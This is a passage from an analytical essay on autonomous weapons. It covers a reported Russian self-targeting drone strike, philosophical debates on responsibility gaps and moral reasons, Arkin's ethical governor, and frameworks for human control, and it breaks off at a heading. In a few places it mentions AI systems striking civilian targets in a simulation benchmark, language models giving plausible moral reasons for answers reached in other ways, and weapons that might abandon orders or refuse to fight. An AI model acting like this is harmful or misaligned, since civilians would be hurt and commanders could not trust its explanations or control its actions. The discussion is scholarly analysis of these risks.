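Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) concedes that a missing antenna alone proves little, because a drone can fly to stored coordinates with decades-old technology. It adds that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson. However, a drone also needs a capable computer if it navigates to a point that a person chose by comparing camera images with stored terrain. An operator could even have marked one particular tank on an aerial photograph before launch. The code is the best evidence against these possibilities, since a list of object types is of little use to a drone that is only flying to a point.

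But the only evidence about the code is what Ukrainian officials have said, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the modules inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were Jetson Orins, which identifies the hardware but not the software. As Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out, the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The drone's exact aim point is also inferred. Kramer's sources thought it was "most likely" the propane tanks, but the drone hit a wall, so there is no damaged tank to confirm this.

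Other evidence fits the Ukrainian account. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya carrying only a camera and a computer had hit a Ukrainian facility. Ukrainian officials date the first tests of these drones in Zaporizhzhia to May. Russia had earlier tried self-targeting on another drone, the V2U, although DroneXL reports that on some of those flights a person had picked the objective and the software controlled only the last part of the flight. This evidence makes it likely that the Molniya could select its own target, but what it selected on 6 July is less certain.

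Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a self-targeting Russian drone killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, makes the broader claim that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's narrower wording is safer, if only because landmines also kill without a human approving each explosion.

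If the Ukrainian account is right, the parts of the attack divide up as follows.

| Part of the attack | What settled it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The destination, one particular petrol station | The operators | Before launch |
| The course, and the terrain images for following it | The operators or developers | Before launch |
| The types of object to attack, such as propane tanks | The developers | During development |
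| Which patterns in a camera image count as a propane tank | Training, apparently in simulation | During development |
| Which object at the station to aim at | The drone's software | On the approach |
| Where the drone exploded | Nobody, since it hit a wall by accident | At impact |

Two people Kramer quoted described the same drone in opposite ways. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that "machines are making decisions to strike". Kushnikov's description fits most of the table, because people picked the city, the station and the kind of object, and would have known all three at launch. The drone made only a small choice, between objects at a single petrol station, and this is the one row that Minaiev's description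 fits. Far more is left undecided at launch when a Harpy searches a wide area for radars.

Humans certainly decided to attack petrol stations. The city's acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, counted 54 drone hits on them in the 24 days to 27 July, according to DroneXL. Local air defence officials told reporters that the autonomous tests had concentrated on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but said they did not know why.

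The three deaths do not belong in the row about target selection. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended them and answers that the operators selected a category of target, not a victim. The software did not select the victims either, and nothing in the forensic findings suggests that it decided to kill them. It was presumably steering for a tank when the drone hit the wall, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall.

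### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

If neither the operators nor the software chose the victims, it can seem that nobody is to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and Sparrow's paper is the best-known argument that autonomous weapons would create one.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in its orders, and that the machine knew the situation and the likely consequences and had reasons for what it did. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted to frighten other soldiers, or was taking revenge for destroyed robots. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

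He then considers whether to put on trial the people who designed or programmed the machine, the officer who ordered its use, or the machine itself. He thinks others cannot be responsible for an action to the extent that it stemmed from the machine's own ends, so the more autonomous the machine is, the weaker the case against its programmers and commander. But he also finds it hard to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible. He concludes that none of the candidates is satisfactory.

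This matters because Sparrow thinks fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone answers for the decision to kill them, and that otherwise we treat them like vermin. Their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. Responsibility also matters in practice, because nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying a culprit. Sparrow accepts that no one is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, and concludes that using them would be unethical.

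The argument covers fewer weapons than its reputation suggests. Sparrow writes that weapons which merely act without immediate human control, such as fire-and-forget missiles, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons. The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia had no reasons or ends of its own, so it looks much more like one of these than like the aircraft in his example. His remark about anti-personnel mines fits it better. He argues that people who use such mines take no responsibility for the decision about who gets killed, and that chance determines which civilians die. This objection is to the conduct of the people who use the weapon, so it applies even if the weapon has no intelligence.

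### Replies to the responsibility gap

In his journal article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Robillard argues that the responsibility gap is an illusion. He calls it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If the weapon is not an agent in the morally relevant sense, he argues, responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, morally no different from any other unforeseeable malfunction on the battlefield. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. It might also have rights, and making it fight wars for us could be a serious wrong.

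This is a strong reply to Sparrow's example. The bomber in the story has knowledge, motives and even a desire for revenge, and it is odd to give a machine all that and then insist that it cannot be to blame. As a general rule, though, the choice between "agent" and "not an agent" is too simple, because something can act for itself and still bear no responsibility. An attack dog that bites a bystander acts on its own impulse, which its handler may have tried to restrain, yet nobody thinks the dog is guilty. Sparrow expects even very advanced machines to fall into a similar grey area. The dog does not help him much, however, because when it bites someone we still look for human fault, asking whether the handler trained it badly or let it off the lead in a crowd.

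Himmelreich made a related argument about commanders in a 2019 paper. The argument for a gap assumes that a commander does not control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm. Himmelreich rejects this because a commander who can either deploy the weapon or leave it behind has a relevant kind of control. He limits the claim to cases where there is a real choice and only deployment carries the risk of harm. He also sets aside what the commander knew, but that matters in practice, because a commander whom the developers have misled about a weapon's failures is in a very different position from one who has read the test reports.

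Himmelreich lists others who hold developers, politicians or the weapon itself responsible, and some who would divide the responsibility. Dividing it is natural when many people shape an attack, but it can give each of them an excuse. A reader commenting on Robillard's post argued that even if somebody is always responsible in principle, the line of people between the programming and the strike may be so long that nobody can work out whom to blame. Robillard accepts that the result may match no individual's intentions, and regards this as a problem with collective action in general. He is probably right about the cause, but that explanation would not tell the families of the dead who was responsible.

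The seriousness of this practical problem depends partly on how armies and governments respond to it. Noorman's *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) treats responsibility for military robots as the result of continuing negotiation among the people involved over what the technology should do and how to assign blame. An army could settle some of this before a launch by requiring a named officer to accept responsibility for whatever the weapon hits. That would be fair only if the officer had the information and authority to refuse.

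Another response is to build machines that people could hold responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes military robots that are sensitive to the moral considerations in their field and respond to criticism and blame. The author thinks engineers will eventually be able to build them, though the robots could not feel pain. It is hard to see what punishing such a machine would add. If blame only changes its future behaviour, engineers can do the same by retraining it, and the victims' families have little reason to feel that anyone has answered for the deaths.

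Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law requires human intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. He wants a treaty that binds states and makes the companies that build such weapons liable. If he reads the law correctly, legislators could close this gap without deciding whether the machine is an agent.

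Zaporizhzhia is an easier case than the ones he worries about. The operators sent the drone to a petrol station, so if the station was a civilian object, they intended to attack it before launch, whichever tank the software then aimed at. The deaths of people nearby were also foreseeable, because an experimental drone flying between apartment buildings with a warhead might hit one. Its commanders cannot defend themselves by saying they didn't understand the machine's choices, because the harm did not depend on those choices.

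Robillard fears that talk of a gap will lead designers and commanders to regard a weapon's actions as nothing to do with them. In this case investigators could at least begin to trace the attack back to people, because the Russians had left the computer unencrypted. Encryption would have made it much harder to recover the list of targets, which was evidence that somebody had trained a weapon to look for propane tanks.

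## What full autonomy would require

If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, the Molniya could pick out an object at a petrol station that matched a short list of types. That meets the standard definition of an autonomous weapon, but many people use "full autonomy" to mean something more, and they disagree about what. Under Britain's 2017 doctrine, a system had to understand intent. Some philosophers say it must choose its own goals or act for moral reasons, and campaigners against these weapons say it must have enough judgement to tell a soldier from a civilian.

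Some of these abilities, such as running for months without supplies or setting its own goals, would make a weapon less dependent on people. Recognising a surrender would not, but it would give people less reason to worry about leaving the weapon alone.

### Endurance and recognition

Endurance is the simplest requirement. The engineer David Kaber expects an autonomous agent to keep functioning in its environment without help. A weapon would need enough energy for the job, a way to cope with damage, and navigation that works after it loses contact with its base. To test this, engineers could send the weapon out, cut the radio link and count the days until it needed human help.

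A small battery-powered drone would not last a day on its own. Larger machines last longer but still need people. Steckler points out that Waymo still employs remote operators in the United States and the Philippines to guide its driverless taxis through difficult situations, even though the taxis have room for bulky sensors and large batteries and drive only on roads the company has validated. Austin Gray, whose company builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that they are still worse than people at detecting whales and dolphins because there is too little training data. Landmines last longest and can stay active for decades, so endurance alone is not a sign of intelligence.

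Recognising targets in unfamiliar settings is harder. Steckler considers this ability necessary if drones are to need fewer people, and includes in it telling friend from foe and a working tank from a destroyed one. A fair test would use terrain absent from the weapon's training data and vehicles its developers had never seen, then compare the results with its usual score.

Steckler found that image-recognition models identify predefined categories of equipment and people reasonably well. But the types of model that drones usually carry have roughly stopped improving on leading benchmarks, and the best object detectors that run on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Developers hope to improve how models interpret context by combining images with language-based reasoning, but such systems still exist mostly in simulations and demonstrations.

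Flying skill is separate from the ability to recognise an opponent. In 2023, software flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. These dogfights were a demanding test of manoeuvre, but they did not test recognition, because everyone knew beforehand which aircraft was the opponent.

### Understanding an order

A commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation should achieve, which subordinates can follow when the plan no longer works. Suppose a unit has orders to guard a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross a river, and the enemy starts building a second bridge two kilometres downstream. Soldiers who understand the intent will move, or at least report what they see, but a machine given only the instruction "guard the bridge" will stay where it is.

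One could test for this ability by giving the machine orders whose literal wording stops serving their purpose halfway through an exercise. A weapon that abandoned its orders whenever it calculated a better plan would be at least as alarming as one that always followed them, so the test would also need cases where the machine should stick to its orders because the commander may know about a danger that it cannot detect.

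Language models have made this requirement seem closer to being met than when Britain adopted it in 2017. They can read an order written in ordinary English, restate its purpose and suggest other ways of achieving it. This is useful at a headquarters, where there is time to check the answer. A small drone would have to do the same from a moving camera image, and such models still run too slowly on its onboard computer. A commander could reasonably accept a model that kept passing the test, even if it remained unclear whether the model really understood the order.

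### Surrender, injury and civilian status

International humanitarian law forbids attacks on people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that autonomous weapons would be unable to recognise such people. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, discusses the difficult cases, including guerrillas without uniforms and civilians who lose their protection by joining the fighting.

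Dombrovszki thinks critics hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than driverless cars. A car in a city has to read a police officer's hand signals and cope with drivers who break the rules, and he doubts that telling combatants from civilians is any harder, though he admits this is speculation. Waymo's experience counts against his view. Its cars still need help even though the company's latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where they operate, and nobody has comparable data for a battlefield.

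People on a battlefield also try to deceive each other. Dombrovszki accepts this but argues that everyone has an interest in keeping combatants and civilians distinct. Guerrillas seem to be an exception, because their survival can depend on looking like civilians.

A test could use actors who surrender in different ways: one raises his hands, another drops his rifle but stays near it, and a third is too badly hurt to do either. Some should pretend to surrender and then reach for a weapon. Drones now in use are far from passing. According to Steckler, telling combatants from noncombatants takes more sophisticated models than finding vehicles does.

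### Ramos's firefight

People often misread battlefields too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it.

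All the inputs matched, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were hurt, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision himself and was responsible for it.

He concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. The obstacle, in his view, is that "AI computes; it does not judge", not that it lacks data or computing power. He gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers weigh behaviour and social cues to work out which, while a computer compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

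The firefight is awkward evidence for this conclusion, because a trained human with good information misjudged the situation. A machine would not necessarily have done better. He may have erred because the intercepts led everyone to expect the enemy, so that the snipers and the gunners interpreted the same ambiguous movement in the same way. Their reports would then have been closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

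Suppose, for illustration, that before any report came in, the movement was equally likely to be the enemy or someone else, and that each report is four times as likely if it was the enemy. Three independent reports raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If the second and third reports only repeat the expectation behind the first, the odds stay near 4 to 1, or 80%. Software that treated the reports as independent would have reached the same wrong conclusion as Ramos, with more confidence than the evidence justified.

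Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. This would be much easier than replacing him. The software would need data he lacked, such as reliable positions for every Ranger on the ridge, but it could leave the decision to him.

### Weighing harm against advantage

Even when a weapon has identified a lawful target, someone must judge whether the attack would be proportionate. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could do this, because the judgement is subjective and depends on context. Dombrovszki replies that assessing proportionality is a computational task, and that machines are better than humans at such tasks.

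Software can estimate how far a blast will reach and how many people are probably inside a building at noon. But the military advantage of destroying a particular bridge depends on what the army plans to do next week, which a drone may have no information about. No calculation can establish how to weigh that advantage against the lives of the people living beside the bridge, so someone has to decide.

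This makes the ability hard to test. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) presents a benchmark that puts language models through simulated conflicts and records which targets they strike. One measure counts strikes on purely civilian targets, and any score above zero is a warning that the model is breaking the rule of distinction. A second measure counts strikes on dual-use infrastructure, which serves both civilians and the armed forces. A high score on this second measure does not mean that the model broke the law, because any of those strikes might have been justified.

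The benchmark can therefore detect a model that bombs civilian targets, but counting dual-use strikes does not measure how well a model weighs harm. Military lawyers would have to assess each strike using the information the model had at the time. Where good lawyers disagreed, there would be no correct answer to score the model against. This checking is more important because current models can write fluent proportionality assessments, and a bad assessment may read as well as a good one.

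### Recognising its own limits

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) treats judgement as a resource that runs down. A commander who is tired or facing too many threats at once will start to miss things. A good commander sees this coming and either takes a nap or hands over a narrower task, for example by letting software intercept incoming missiles. Wood and Rebera think no rule can replace the honesty and courage this takes.

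They are writing about the people who use these systems, but a weapon acting alone would need some counterpart to that ability. It would have to detect that a scene differs from anything it was built for, and then hold its fire. A confidence score may not reveal the difference, because a typical image classifier divides its confidence among the categories it has. If those are tank, truck and car, it will classify a combine harvester as one of them, possibly with a high score. Adding a "none of these" category helps only with the sorts of object the developers thought to include.

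A test would include objects from outside the categories and record how often the weapon held fire. It would also have to count how often the weapon held fire without good reason, since a weapon that never fires would otherwise get a perfect score.

Waymo's cars have a civilian version of this ability, since a car in difficulty can get instructions from a remote operator. A drone whose communications are jammed can't get instructions, but it can still break off the attack. However, an army under pressure may set a low threshold for continuing so that the drone seldom breaks off.

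### Choosing its own ends

Under the requirements so far, people could still set all of the weapon's goals. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that only agents that can choose the principles and goals they live by have moral autonomy. It argues that the robots and drone swarms of the near future inherit their goals from us, so they can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. Kaber and Sparrow also treat choosing one's own goals as part of full autonomy.

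It is hard to think of a test that would settle whether a machine had chosen its own goal. A machine might announce a new goal because its developers had unknowingly trained it to do so. A goal that the machine kept, revised and defended over a long period, across many unrelated situations, would be better evidence, though a sceptic could still trace it to the training data, much as one can trace a person's values to their parents.

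AI agents already set intermediate goals, such as finding a file they need for an assigned task. No weapon known to be in service chooses its ultimate purpose, and armies have little reason to want one that does. Dombrovszki points out that armies are not trying to build weapons with general, human-like intelligence. He thinks such intelligence would be a drawback, because a weapon needs only the skills that help it carry out its orders.

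### Acting for moral reasons

The most demanding requirement comes from the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. In 2015 they set out to find objections that better technology could not remove. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, puts their first argument into three steps:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, which means that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
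2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

For the second step, Wood and Rebera rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that any set of moral rules, however carefully written, will eventually produce a case where applying it mechanically seems wrong. Their military example is the "naked soldier". A sniper has an enemy in his sights but hesitates when he sees that the man is bathing or enjoying the sun. The target is lawful, and software might identify it correctly, but what the sniper sees makes him question whether he should shoot.

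The first step is weaker because it assumes that programmers have to write out whatever a machine is to do, and trained systems do not work that way. Philosophical Disquisitions made this objection in 2015, suggesting that a machine could infer moral principles from a large set of sample cases. The objection is stronger now that language models can discuss unfamiliar moral cases in detail without having been given a complete list of principles. Wood and Rebera still argue that if these human abilities were codifiable, somebody would probably have coded them by now, which overlooks the possibility that a machine could learn them from examples. Their better argument is that nobody can train a targeting system on every factor that might matter, whereas a person can still hold back because of something they were not looking for.

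The second argument would apply even to a machine whose decisions were always correct. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He takes no pleasure in harming people, but the harm gives him no reason to hold back. He likes following orders, attacks only lawful targets, causes no excessive harm and is very effective. They expect readers to feel that it is wrong to send such a man to kill, and they think an autonomous weapon has the same defect, because it cannot act for the right reasons.

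They call this a pro tanto objection, meaning a genuine reason against using the weapon that other reasons can outweigh. If the weapon spared many more civilians than soldiers would, using it might still be right overall. Two of the three, Purves and Jenkins, later wrote *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* with Skerker. That paper bases a similar objection on the claim that a machine cannot understand the value of human life.

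Several philosophers reject the sociopath argument. Dombrovszki doubts that each soldier needs the right intention, and thinks it may be enough for the commander to have it. He also argues that the objection would count against driverless cars, which sometimes face choices about whom to endanger. Purves and his colleagues reply that cars rarely make such choices and that nobody builds them for that purpose. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) calls their argument unsound.

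*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies more directly. Some soldiers kill out of hatred or revenge, and the paper argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. This is persuasive about soldiers' own motives, but commanders can also be cruel, and a machine would carry out a cruel commander's orders without the reluctance some soldiers would feel.

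Some moral objections to autonomous weapons depend on whether the machine or its commander does the killing. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, but concedes that the strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself kills. If a commander kills by means of the robot, the objection rests on conventions about what respect requires. The sociopath argument has the same difficulty. Nobody asks whether a missile acted for the right reasons, and a Harpy's software seems no more capable of having reasons than a missile's. A more sophisticated machine might itself do the killing, but then it would be harder to insist that it could not have moral reasons.

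Testing whether a machine acts for moral reasons would be harder than testing for any other ability. An examiner could change one morally important detail, such as whether a man has dropped his rifle, and see whether the machine's behaviour changed. But a sociopath would also pass this test, so passing would not show that the machine acted for moral reasons. Asking the machine to explain itself does not solve the problem, because a language model can give an excellent moral reason for an answer it reached in some other way.

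### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks a weapon does not need moral reasons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that robots will never behave perfectly in war but could eventually obey its laws better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it need not protect itself, so it can wait when a target is uncertain. He also thinks it can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Ramos's firefight looks like another example.

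Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and Marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Those who were very angry were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants. These are self-reports from one war, and they mostly concern attitudes and lesser abuses, not unlawful killings, but they make it hard to assume that a human soldier will follow the rules. Heller (2023), an international lawyer, similarly complains that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary human who perceives accurately and understands rationally.

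Arkin's laboratory designed software called an ethical governor, which sits between a robot's control system and its weapons. Whenever the control system proposes an attack, the governor takes it through four steps:

1. It turns sensor data and intelligence into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". The robot must also have identified the target with a certainty above a threshold that people set before the mission.
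2. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's own rules. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation, meaning a rule that requires force in this situation, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
4. It searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that will destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If the remaining harm is more than the target's importance allows, it blocks the attack.

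In a 2009 simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside its permitted zone. The control system proposed an attack, but the governor, a component that checked proposed attacks, blocked it because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In a second scenario, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor allowed a strike after finding a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

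The governor allowed the strike because of a table in which its designers had graded targets from one to five by military importance and set how much civilian harm each grade could justify, from none for grade one up to a high level for grade five. The designers called these values purely hypothetical. A real army would have to choose its own, and the moral judgement would lie in that choice, since the governor only looks up the values.

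The design also depends on the statements in the first step being true. A governor given Ramos's reports would probably have received the false statement that the target was the enemy, and no later step could have corrected it. Arkin lists the need for better ways to tell combatants from noncombatants among the unsolved problems, and describes the whole project as very preliminary.

Fixed places are easier to protect. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* applies Arkin's design to the 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The rules loaded into the weapon would include the coordinates of hospitals and schools, and would forbid it to fire on anything displaying a red cross or red crescent. This is a realistic safeguard if someone has loaded the right coordinates, and the weapon needs no moral understanding to apply it.

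Another way to avoid the need for moral understanding is to restrict where the weapon is used. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri, who argued in 2018 that such weapons need not be sophisticated moral deliberators. A conscientious commander need only use them where the weapons can identify sufficient conditions for permissible harm. A ship's gun facing incoming missiles on the open sea fits this description well, but a drone in a town fits it only if the commander can be confident that no civilians are left there.

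### What an army would want

Endurance, recognising targets and protected people, and holding fire in unfamiliar surroundings are engineering goals. They may take a long time to reach, and recognising a surrender may take longest, but engineers can write a test for each and measure their progress. Interpreting intent is mostly an engineering goal too, if a commander cares only about what the machine does. Engineers can also improve the estimates of harm used to judge proportionality, but people will still have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

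Whether a machine could have ends of its own or act for moral reasons is a philosophical question that weapons tests cannot answer. An army can use a weapon without knowing the answer. It would also have good reason to avoid building a machine that could do either. Commanders should want a weapon that will not attack a hospital, but few would want one that might refuse to fight because it judged its own side to be in the wrong.

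## What human control of a weapon means

Human control of a weapon is people's ability to determine and limit what it attacks, where and when. No weapon in service can weigh the value of a bridge against the lives of the people beside it, so people have to make that judgement. They can make it in advance, by limiting what the weapon may attack, or during the attack, by watching and intervening. Governments that disagree on much else in this field say they favour human control, but they differ over how much of it must remain after launch.

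### Before launch and during the attack

Before launch, people can set the target profile, the area the weapon may search, how long it may search, and rules such as turning back if it finds nothing. During the attack, someone may be able to watch the video, approve or reject a target, or call the attack off.

People can have a great deal of one kind of control over a weapon and none of the other. For example, a torpedo might be allowed to attack only one class of warship, recognised by engine noise, inside a closed naval zone and for no more than six hours. Its users have set tight limits, but nobody can contact it once it is under water. By contrast, a pilot might fly a drone by hand with no instructions except to see what is out there. Nobody has set a target profile or an area, but the pilot can look at each possible target and turn the drone away until the last second.

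The Russian operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone seem to have had considerable control over it before launch and none afterwards, and they used that control to send it to a petrol station. Control gives people the means to obey the law if they intend to, but it does not make an attack lawful.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The group started from two claims it expected almost everyone to accept: a machine should not use force without any human control, and a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. It included the word "meaningful" to exclude this second kind of control.

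In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that such control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Users also need accurate information about the weapon, the surroundings and the result they want. People must be able to act and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. Much of this can happen before launch, but the group wanted control over individual attacks, because a commander who approves a month of attacks at once has very little control over any of them.

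The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in 2018, with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

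Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy a supply depot at night because the civilian workers go home at six. If a night shift turns up and the drone attacks anyway, it fails the tracking condition because it did not respond when the officer's reason for thinking the attack acceptable no longer held. The tracing condition fails if the engineers understand only the software and the officer understands only the mission.

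Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon. A drone that detected the workers and turned back could meet the tracking condition without a radio link, while an operator's approval of every target would do nothing to meet it. Oddly, a drone that hit a hospital exactly as a cruel commander wished would arguably fail the tracking condition because the commander's reasons were not moral ones, even though most people would say the commander had excellent control of the drone. The two conditions therefore work better as a standard for responsible use than as a test of who controls a weapon.

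### Appropriate judgement and human command

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2018 the United States told the UN expert group that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that judgement does not require manual control. An officer can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator.

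This standard suits a ship under missile attack, where nobody has time to approve each shot. But the Pentagon decides what is appropriate, so outsiders can rarely show that a weapon fails to meet the standard. "Meaningful" is just as vague, but outsiders could check some of the conditions that Roff and Moyes attached to it, such as whether the user had accurate information about the area.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They think people should move from controlling robots to commanding them as the robots become more capable. Their model is mission command, a practice that began in the Prussian army and has been adopted by NATO. The commander states the intent, decides how much risk is acceptable and describes the desired outcome, then trusts subordinates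 to work out the rest. In the Australian doctrine they follow, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is narrower and means directing how others carry out their orders.

Their criticism is overstated, because neither Article 36 nor Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require micromanagement. The larger difficulty is that mission command depends on the subordinate. A captain gives a lieutenant freedom because the lieutenant understands the purpose of the operation, has proved competent and will have to answer for what happens. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether a machine could meet each principle of mission command, and for several they answer "Yes and No". A commander who gave today's drones the same freedom would lack most of these grounds for trust.

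### The SIPRI and Red Cross scheme

A more practical approach is to list what people can limit. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, did this for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. Because the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, they recommend combining three types of measure:

- **Limits on the weapon's parameters:** what type of target it may attack and for what task, over what area and time, with how large an effect, and how it shuts down or fails safely.
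- **Limits on the environment:** using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
- **Human–machine interaction:** letting someone supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

The first two are mostly set before launch, while supervision takes place during the attack. Boulanin and colleagues propose a legal test of whether the user can be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and limit them as the law requires.

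Suppose a commander combines these measures in one mission. The commander sends four drones, each with one small warhead, to search 20 square kilometres of farmland for tracked armoured vehicles for up to 30 minutes. Soldiers have evacuated the farms and closed the roads, and an operator watches the video and can abort a strike.

Some civilians will get past the roadblocks. Suppose that one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre every five hours, which is 0.2 vehicles per square kilometre per hour. Suppose also that the drones see every vehicle, that the software mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for targets, and that the operator stops half of the resulting attacks. The expected number of wrongful strikes in one mission is then

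20 km² × 0.5 hours × 0.2 vehicles × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.02,

or two in every hundred missions. The table loosens one limit at a time and leaves the others as planned.

| Limit loosened | Change | Civilian vehicles met per mission | Wrongful strikes per 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mission as planned | 2 | 2 |
| Time | 6 hours instead of 30 minutes | 24 | 24 |
| Area | 200 km² instead of 20 km² | 20 | 20 |
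| Target type | Any truck as well as armoured vehicles | 2 | About 30 |
| Environment | Roads open, with 5 vehicles per km² per hour | 50 | 50 |
| Supervision | No operator | 2 | 4 |

The effects of loosening the time and area limits multiply. If the commander loosens both, the drones meet 240 civilian vehicles and the expected number of wrongful strikes is more than two per mission. The real effect could be worse, because an area ten times as large may include a town, and after six hours the commander's information about who is there will be out of date.

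The figure for target type assumes that three in ten of the civilian vehicles are trucks. Better recognition software would not reduce this figure, because it would correctly identify them as trucks. This is one reason the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to carrying passengers. The bus may change from a lawful target to a protected object within hours without looking any different.

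Removing the operator makes the least difference in the table because the other limits are so tight. With the roads open, the operator prevents 50 wrongful strikes in a hundred missions instead of two. But a civilian vehicle then turns up every 36 seconds on average instead of every 15 minutes, and an operator that busy would probably stop fewer than half of the mistakes.

The mission also depends on the commander knowing which machines are taking part. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes networks in which one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike, with roles changing as circumstances change. A limit loaded into four drones is of little use if a fifth machine with a different target profile chooses their targets.

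### A drone that has lost its link

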